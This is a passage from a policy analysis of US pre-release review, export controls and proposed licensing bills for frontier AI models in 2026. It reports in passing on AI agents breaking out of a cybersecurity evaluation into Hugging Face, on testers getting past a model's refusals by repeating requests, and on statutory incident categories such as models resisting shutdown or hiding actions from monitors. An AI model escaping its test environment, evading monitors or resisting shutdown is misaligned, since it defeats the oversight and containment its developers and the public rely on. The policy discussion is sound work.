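The break-ins are weaker evidence for a 30-day review. The failures were in how developers isolated their tests, which officials who receive a nearly finished model may not examine. OpenAI and Anthropic had been under testing agreements with the government since 2024, longer than any other developer, and the agreements did not prevent the break-ins. More testing could even add to the danger, since each new hacking test gives a model another chance to get out.

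The incidents fit better with another part of the defenders' case, the value of regular contact. At Black Hat, Cairncross described a network of connections between government and industry that would already exist when a breach occurred and could adapt to it. The order also lets developers consult officials about models still under development, well before the 30 days begin. A company that talks to the government every week can report an escape within hours, though a voluntary scheme doesn't require it to report its own failure.

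### Developers that decline

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House science policy adviser, can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process. This is a serious problem for the head-start argument, because a single developer that released a model as capable as Mythos without warning could end the head start for everyone, even if its rivals had cooperated.

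Defenders can answer that few companies build such models and that most of them already cooperate. Five had signed testing agreements by May 2026. Ferren expects the leading American developers to take part, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later." Ferren is probably right, but that means the voluntary scheme depends partly on the prospect of stricter regulation.

The government itself also created a gap in August, when the White House told major developers that the testing program would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the administration wants such models from American developers to spread around the world. Early access matters most for these models because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A compulsory American review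 could close part of this gap, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model.

### Export controls beside a voluntary scheme

The June suspension of Anthropic's models led to a more damaging objection. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the framework, and says it is backed by the threat of immediate export controls. If officials can take a product off the market when its developer says no, the developer's consent means little. A cyber law expert quoted by Bloomberg Government feared that the suspension would instead discourage cooperation, asking why any developer would cooperate in future if Anthropic believed that inaccurate government testing had led to such drastic action.

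The White House official who denied clearing GPT-5.6 relied on the order's disclaimer about licensing. A fuller reply would add that the Commerce Department's power dates from 2018 and that the order did not create or enlarge it. The department has used that power once to restrict a released AI model, after a report of a particular weakness, and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. A fire marshal's power to close a dangerous building does not make every voluntary safety inspection a license, and the same reasoning applies to voluntary testing of AI models.

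This reply describes the order accurately but is less convincing about how officials behaved. They had already threatened Anthropic with export controls in the spring, and in June one of them said that every model at the level of Mythos had to go through the administration, which is a general rule and not a response to one weakness. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, an anonymous source said that Washington had also cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. That contradicts the White House official's claim that no permission was required. Both speakers are unnamed, so it is hard to know whom to believe.

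Defenders of early access without a license must show that a developer can decline the review, launch on its chosen date and face no penalty for declining. Missing the testers' advice would not be a penalty, because the advice is part of the review, but losing an unrelated federal contract would be. Officials could still act against a dangerous model, as long as they would have done the same to a participant's model with the same flaw.

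No developer of a model at the level of Mythos is publicly known to have refused the government early access. Kosiba would not say which companies were talking to the NSA, and the White House has kept the framework secret, so outsiders would not know if a company had declined without consequence. The administration could greatly strengthen its case by disclosing one such refusal, with the company's consent.

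## The case against any government approval before release

Some critics reject any government approval before release, whether a law requires it or officials merely expect it. They include Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Much of the argument dates from May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might require proof that advanced models were safe before release, much as it does for drugs. These critics generally accept that some models are dangerous, but they object to giving officials the power to delay a launch.

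### Permission as leverage

A developer spends heavily on a frontier model before earning any revenue from it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that an administration with the power to hold up that revenue "can extract concessions" from the developer. In his example, officials start with a demand that may be sensible, asking for evidence that the model has guardrails against helping users build cyber weapons. A later administration could, without any new legal power, ask the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X." Loesel cites China as a warning, saying that a light registration rule there grew into a veto over what AI products may output.

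*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) compares AI models to publishing. American law punishes fraud and defamation after publication but does not make authors get approval first. Even the narrow exception for former national security officials, who must submit their books for review, has led to years of disputes over delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says drug-style approval sounds much like a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before expressing something. The First Amendment generally forbids prior restraints. This legal argument depends on courts treating a model's release as expression. It is stronger against a review of a model's political answers than against a test of whether the model can write working exploits.

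The June talks between Anthropic and the government support part of Loesel's prediction. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after adding a classifier and promising officials earlier access, staff and computing power, though no published rule required any of these. But the reported concessions all concerned security. The rest of the prediction, that officials would go on to demand changes in what a model says about politics, is still a forecast.

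Opponents also expect companies to spend more effort on dealing with officials and less on their products. Castro writes that AI labs would compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning." In the week after the shutdown, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that companies without clear rules could find themselves "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy." Amazon's chief executive called Treasury Secretary Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing and was feuding with the National Cyber Director over who should lead the response. In a system like that, companies benefit from knowing whom to call, even if a call doesn't always bring a faster answer.

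### Who can afford to wait

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that established firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of review much more easily than startups can. The essay on an FDA for AI sums up this cost argument as "paperwork favors the powerful." Lyons adds that economists were less surprised than most when Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, since regulation can shield a firm from competition. He also expects companies to make their products more alike to pass review, which would leave them fewer ways to compete.

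How much this matters depends on where the government sets the threshold. A startup that trains a modest model would probably never meet the NSA's definition of a covered frontier model, so it would have nothing to submit. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* criticizes the White House's improvised approach but favors an approval requirement limited to the leading labs' biggest models, with formal procedures that are hard to abuse. The burden would fall mainly on the next company trying to reach the frontier, which might have only one model to sell and no older products to bring in revenue while it waited for approval.

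Delay also harms the public. According to the essay on an FDA for AI, the Food and Drug Administration first approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. Experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when an approved drug does harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, so they tend to be cautious. The same incentive could affect officials who review AI models.

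The essay's next comparison is weaker. It compares the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to reach the market with the 10 to 15 months in which AI models are released and replaced. The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including laboratory work and clinical trials, whereas the executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model that already exists.

### Worse than an "FDA for AI"

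After the government cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that it might be worse than an open one. He has no fondness for the FDA, which he accuses of imposing extra drug reviews for political reasons, and he considers its kind of approval undesirable for AI. But he thinks an agency of that kind at least works under constraints that were missing in June:

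- **Technical criteria.** The FDA must tie its decisions to specific risks. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made the two AI models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.
- **A record.** Under a process set by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons, which scientists and companies could then criticize. Anthropic received only verbal evidence, and the public learned of the jailbreak through the press.
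- **An appeal.** Anthropic got the restrictions lifted through private negotiations. Londoño calls the informal process "essentially undisputable."
- **A mandate from Congress.** A law that creates a review also says what the reviewers may and may not do. Londoño sees no such limit when officials can reach for whatever existing power suits them.

Kevin Frazier, also writing for Cato, had made a similar case the day after Lutnick's letter. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) argues that people must be able to know the rules in advance, that officials must act only where they have clear authority, and that the government must treat like cases alike. Anthropic was not the only company offering models with advanced hacking skills, so Frazier reasons that if the restriction was lawful and necessary, other labs should have received letters too. None is known to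 have received one. Officials would answer that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but nobody outside the government could check that claim without a published threshold.

Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch, so the Fable case is weak evidence for Londoño's inference that companies which refuse the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. Londoño also writes that nobody had any indication that officials might use export controls, but officials had threatened Anthropic with them that spring. Other companies may not have known about the threat.

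His complaint about criteria has held up better. He made it before agencies finished the voluntary framework, but the framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner noted. Lyons, however, doubts that good criteria are possible. He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, while a language model can behave in unexpected ways across a nearly infinite range of uses, so a certificate of safety would give false comfort. That is a good reason to reject Hassett's demand for proof of safety, but a weaker objection to measuring a model's ability to do one thing, such as break into a simulated network, and reporting the result.

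### The lead over open-weight models

Opponents also argue that approval would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that compares models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Delaying a release by 30 days would therefore use up about 32% of that lead.

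The share could be larger. Kimi's weights, the files people need to run the model themselves, came out on November 4, only 64 days after Fable 5.1. The other 29 days came after that release. For those 64 days, Anthropic could sell that level of ability while nobody could download an equally capable model, and a 30-day hold would have taken up nearly half of that time.

For hacking, the only ability that counts under the executive order, the lead is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found a range of four to seven months, as reported in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

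| Measure of the lead | Length | Share used by a 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out (Raschka) | 64 days | 47% |
| General ability, on December 3 (Raschka) | 93 days | 32% |
| Hacking, July (AISI) | 4–7 months | 14–25% |
| Hacking, October (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | 14–16% |

These percentages leave out several things. Raschka compares public releases and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer can still use its model for research during a hold, so it loses more of its head start in sales than in technology. The 30 days may also overlap with testing the company would have done anyway. GPT-5.6's broad launch came 13 days late, about a seventh of 93 days. But the order caps only the review itself, so a wait could run past 30 days.

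The lost time also doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If a company launches a better model every three months and each one waits 30 days, every launch is 30 days late, so a 93-day lead shrinks to 63 days and stays there. The lead would keep shrinking only if the waits also slowed development of later models, for example by reducing the revenue that pays for them.

Writers on export policy worry more about lost trust than about delay. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, told Axios that the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign users undermined its own program for exporting American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the shutdown that depending on American models is risky. They point to the Chinese company Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2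 the next day and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. They also report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

The shutdown cannot explain much of that growth, since most of it must have come earlier, and Z.ai must have begun training its model before the shutdown. The shutdown may still have made the sales pitch more persuasive. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not oppose regulation at home, and they weaken part of the competition argument by pointing out that China also requires a security assessment before a public launch, yet its AI industry has kept moving quickly.

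### Releases that nobody can recall

If officials are allowed to act only after a release, they may be too late to stop a dangerous open-weight model. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" when the model has dangerous abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Epoch AI found that another open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

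Castro replies that an American approval requirement would not stop this, because people could still download foreign models. Raschka's figures support him for now. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 1. Ergo scored 323 on a general index of ability, below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for almost four weeks. Blocking Ergo would have done little to limit the general ability available to people, though the index could fail to reflect a particular skill in hacking or biology.

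Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Castro's answer would fail if an American company published the weights of a model more capable than any already available for download. Neither lawsuits nor a later order could undo that release, and Londoño and Loesel do not explain in their articles what should happen then. The argument for requiring government approval before release is strongest for such models, though the White House's voluntary framework reportedly excludes them.

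Requiring approval before release would also do nothing about models in internal use, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in an article reposted by Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from such use. She also argued that barriers to release would lengthen the time when only the company has access to a model.

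### What opponents would accept

Lyons would rely on companies' own caution and on lawsuits. He notes that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without any government order, and he expects court cases to show over time which abilities and design choices cause real injury. Industry standards could then develop from those cases. Lawsuits would work best for harms that are common and easy to trace. A hospital that loses its records to hackers may never learn which model they used, and one catastrophic attack could do more damage than any developer could pay for.

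Castro wants Congress to increase funding for the government's testing center and wants everyone to fix insecure software. Loesel also supports voluntary testing at the center. He endorses a proposal by Ball and Frazier for labs to share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release, so the government can find threats and coordinate a response.

That proposal, from early May, closely resembles what Trump ordered in June, and by July Londoño was calling the outcome a disguised license. The two positions are compatible only if officials cannot punish a company for going ahead with a release. Making testing voluntary does not by itself prevent such punishment, because the power to punish comes from other laws. Londoño has since argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) that limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies are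 as urgent as limits on the companies.

He therefore wants Congress to pass rules that apply only to significant risks and include checks on the officials who enforce them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) argues that a federal law should also override the states' AI laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. After the midterm elections, Londoño wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress favored heavy regulation but that any bill would need to survive a presidential veto, which he saw as an opportunity for a lighter law. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) would reserve new forms of oversight for clear market failures and for cases where uncertainty about the rules is blocking important work.

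Londoño does not say in his July article whether officials could still stop a launch under the law he wants. If they could, he would be accepting a license, though a much narrower one than Hassett had in mind.

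## The case for a license set by statute

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. He says the June restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. He objects that one president could impose such restrictions alone, in secret and without a law written for the purpose. Because the framework is unpublished, he writes, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leave out the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody.

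Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Each use would require public disclosure and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These checks would apply "regardless of the authority used," so a president could not avoid them by using export controls instead. They would also cover open-weight models. Conner does not say how long a restriction could last or what officials would have to prove.

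Supporters of a statute disagree about whether Congress should create a license or a power to stop a release. A license requires an official's approval before launch, so a slow official delays the model, while a stop power lets the model launch unless an official blocks it.

### Approval regulation and its legal obstacles

Mark and Scher (2025) set out the scholarly case for a true license in *Governing AI R&D*. They examine approval regulation, under which a developer must show that a product is safe before legally going ahead with it. For AI, they consider three points at which the government could require approval: training a model, publishing its weights, and offering it to customers online. Aviation and nuclear power also require approval at more than one stage. An aircraft maker needs one certificate for a design and another to manufacture it, and a nuclear plant needs permission to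 be built and then to operate.

Mark and Scher argue for acting early mainly because governments usually regulate after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher doubt that society could recover in the same way from an AI system that was more capable than people and pursued goals its developers never intended. Their argument is strong for irreversible harms, but it gives less support to a license aimed at ordinary hacking, from which victims usually recover.

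A license would face three legal obstacles, the first being whether an agency has the authority to impose it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court found no such permission for a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can impose general restrictions on frontier models. NIST has no regulatory powers, and the Defense Production Act, which Biden's 2023 order invoked, exists to secure supplies for national defense. The Commerce Department withdrew its June letter to Anthropic before any court had ruled on whether export-control law provides the missing authority.

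The second obstacle is delay. White House review of a major draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final text can take 90 more. The total is 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. The agency also needs separate clearance to send the same questions to ten or more companies. The steps Mark and Scher list for that clearance take 208 days, plus 60 for the last White House review. The models may have changed by then, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from many of these requirements. The exemptions have a drawback, because public comment is also how outsiders learn what standard the agency has in mind and object to it.

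The third obstacle is the rule against prior restraint, which opponents of approval also invoke. A leading case on software, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, concerned the export license a researcher needed to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court in California agreed with him that software could be speech, but the ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They do not expect courts to protect the weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. If they are right, the government would have the most freedom to restrict the release of weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can recall.

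Even if a model's release counts as speech, a license could survive. Courts treat an outright ban on publication most harshly. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish secret documents because the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. A licensing scheme can pass if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
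- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A licensing scheme that applies regardless of what the speech is about may not need all four safeguards. Some safety tests would be hard to fit within that exception, because checking whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon means judging the content of its answers. The hold on Fable 5 lacked at least the first and last safeguards.

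### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a private auditor to check it. They would also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches. The Commerce Department's testing center would license the auditors. The summary does not mention any requirement that the models themselves be approved.

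In July the two representatives turned the draft's section on frontier models into a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the private auditors and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, a power that the summary of the draft did not list.

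Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the homeland security secretary a stop power. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | On what test | For how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A court, if a federal or state attorney general asks | The developer broke the disclosure or audit rules | As the court orders | Ordinary court appeal |
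| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing decided within 30 days; court review after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A listed incident has already occurred | No limit stated | Petition within 48 hours, answered in 5 days; appeals court within 60 days |

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to a license. It would require developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that this testing would have to come before a model went on the market. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July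 21, would also set up testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has focused on what the government should know about developers. Its May *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on the software and computing power around the model. In October the group proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). Such disclosure could reveal dangerous work long before a launch, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to stop that work.

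Any of the bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act's July 23 referral to House committees as its last action. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to get his bill "across the finish line this year," according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

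### How a stop order would have worked in June

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force on June 12, Lutnick could have taken Fable 5 offline with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. He would first have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. In the order, he would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction, and name any repair that would help, a list Anthropic did not get in June.

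Congress would have received a copy by June 15. Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, with access to all the information Lutnick had relied on, and he would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A decision would have been due by July 22. The provisional order would have lapsed by July 27 unless he replaced it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and which he could have renewed any number of times by making new findings. Anthropic could also have applied at any time to have the order lifted, with an answer due within 14 days.

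Fable actually returned on July 1, three weeks before the latest date the bill would have allowed for a hearing decision. The bill would have given Anthropic better reasons and a record to argue from, but not necessarily a faster release. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not have reviewed a provisional order until there was a final order, which they could overturn only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Of the four First Amendment safeguards, the bill does reasonably well on standards and on the burden of proof at the hearing, and worst on court review.

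The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain serious crimes or attacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending." Read literally, the risk has to exist now but the harm could be years away, which makes the standard looser than the word "imminent" suggests.

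Anthropic's main defense in June was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The bill excludes risks from publicly accessible information only if that information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The comparison with rivals would therefore not have settled whether the exclusion applied.

The most important clause for the debate over de facto licensing makes this procedure the only one allowed. No official, "including the President," could restrict a frontier model in any other way on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that broke this rule, and the order would be unenforceable. Supporters of a statute want the government to give up its improvised powers in exchange for an explicit one.

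As drafted, the clause applies only when officials act wholly or largely on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same concern and argue that the clause did not apply. The clause would also do little about a request like the one OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6. It covers any action that has the effect of limiting a release, but a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

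### Acting after an incident

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," but the text of the Kill Switch Act is narrower. The homeland security secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct nobody intended. Officials could not have used this power merely because someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

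The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the break-in that gave it momentum. It covers incidents only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the agents have escaped, and OpenAI could argue the opposite, because the bill does not settle the question.

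An order would take effect without a prior hearing and would have no expiry date. A petition the secretary did not answer within five days would count as refused. But a developer could go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted the "catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Any power to order a stop has that problem, so time limits and access to courts matter more than which department holds it.

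### Laws that let a model launch first

California and the European Union regulate frontier models without requiring approval before release. California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), calls this approach an answer to an evidence dilemma. Acting too early can lock in bad rules, and waiting can leave people exposed, so the law first collects information. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Under SB 53, public bodies can tell whether a company followed its own plan, but the law offers little help if the plan was inadequate and the model is about to launch.

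The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Much as Conner proposes, the law lets officials remove a model without requiring every developer to get permission before launch. But removal, like any action after launch, comes too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

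### Whether a statute would make things worse

A statute could make a temporary, improvised barrier to release permanent, and the largest companies would help write its rules. The June hold ended when officials changed their minds, but a power that Congress creates usually lasts until Congress repeals it. The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, a limit that *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defends as a way to force Congress to stay involved. The FRONTIER Act has no end date for its stop power or its limits on state law.

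Companies are already trying to shape the legislation. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes OpenAI's approach to the states as "reverse federalism," in which Congress adopts the leading state laws as national rules and then bars states from adding others. OpenAI also wanted mandatory government evaluations of the most capable models, but wrote that the testing center should not "approve or block deployments," according to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. The FRONTIER Act matches OpenAI's position on state law but contradicts it on blocking deployments. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, one of the bill's backers, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation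 still wanted changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

Supporters can answer that a license already exists in practice. In June a chief executive could influence a rival's release with a phone call, and the public learned of it only through the press. Even if companies lobby over a bill, critics can at least read its text, and members of Congress must defend their votes. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that without a clear statute, both governments and developers may be unsure how to handle advanced systems.

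The bill's thresholds also partly address the worry about incumbents. Its twice-yearly assessments by licensed auditors would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A challenger that had spent less than $1 billion would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents, but would not need an auditor. The thresholds track a developer's size better than the danger of its models. Officials could raise them but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained cheaply could stay outside the law until Congress acted again. The thresholds also do not address whether reviewers might come to favor established firms.

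The reply fails if Congress creates a new way to restrict releases and leaves the old one available. The FRONTIER Act has this gap, and to close it Congress would have to extend the exclusivity clause to every national security ground for restricting a release. Congress could also limit the risk that the power to stop releases becomes permanent by giving it an expiry date, as the earlier draft did for its limits on state law.

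## Why companies comply with requests they may refuse

In July 2026 a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls, whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the process in the June executive order, and that companies now know this (S&P Global, 2026). *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that at about the same time a White House official again denied, this time to CNBC, that the government approves companies' releases.

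Both statements can be literally true. The order contains no penalty for refusing to give officials early access to a model, so any penalty has to come from another power. Kessler's answer is the clearest public link between the order and such a power. He gave it after OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6, so it is better evidence of what developers have had to expect since July than of what OpenAI feared in June.

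### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter tells one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a license to export a named item. It takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications, do not have to approve a letter. Those departments did not formally review the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June.

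According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the legal grounds Lutnick cited in that letter were the Export Control Reform Act's section on interim controls and a regulation on items that might reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

Neither ground clearly covers Lutnick's restriction. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, interim controls apply to technologies that agencies have identified through a joint process with a public comment period. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler's testimony suggests that he had not. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's restriction covered foreign nationals from every country.

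Both grounds also require an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. Rozenshtein still considers the government's authority plausible, because export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might include some. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another possible defense of that authority, that foreign labs could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay doubts this defense would work, because engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national in the United States as an export.

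A company that receives a letter can apply for a license, negotiate or sue. An application will probably fail, because the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial. Willfully defying the letter can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, according to the text of the act on GovInfo.

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, before any ruling. The law firm HSF Kramer suggested to clients that negotiation might bring faster and better results than litigation. That is probably sound advice for any one company, but if every company follows it, no court will decide whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

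### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the Pentagon exclude a product on security grounds from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. The Pentagon used the law against Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, unrelated to pre-deployment testing, in which Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

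Ten days passed between the government's demand and its order to remove Claude, according to an account of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

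Anthropic went to court and got conflicting rulings. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, three weeks after the 180 days ended, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as HSF Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

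Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

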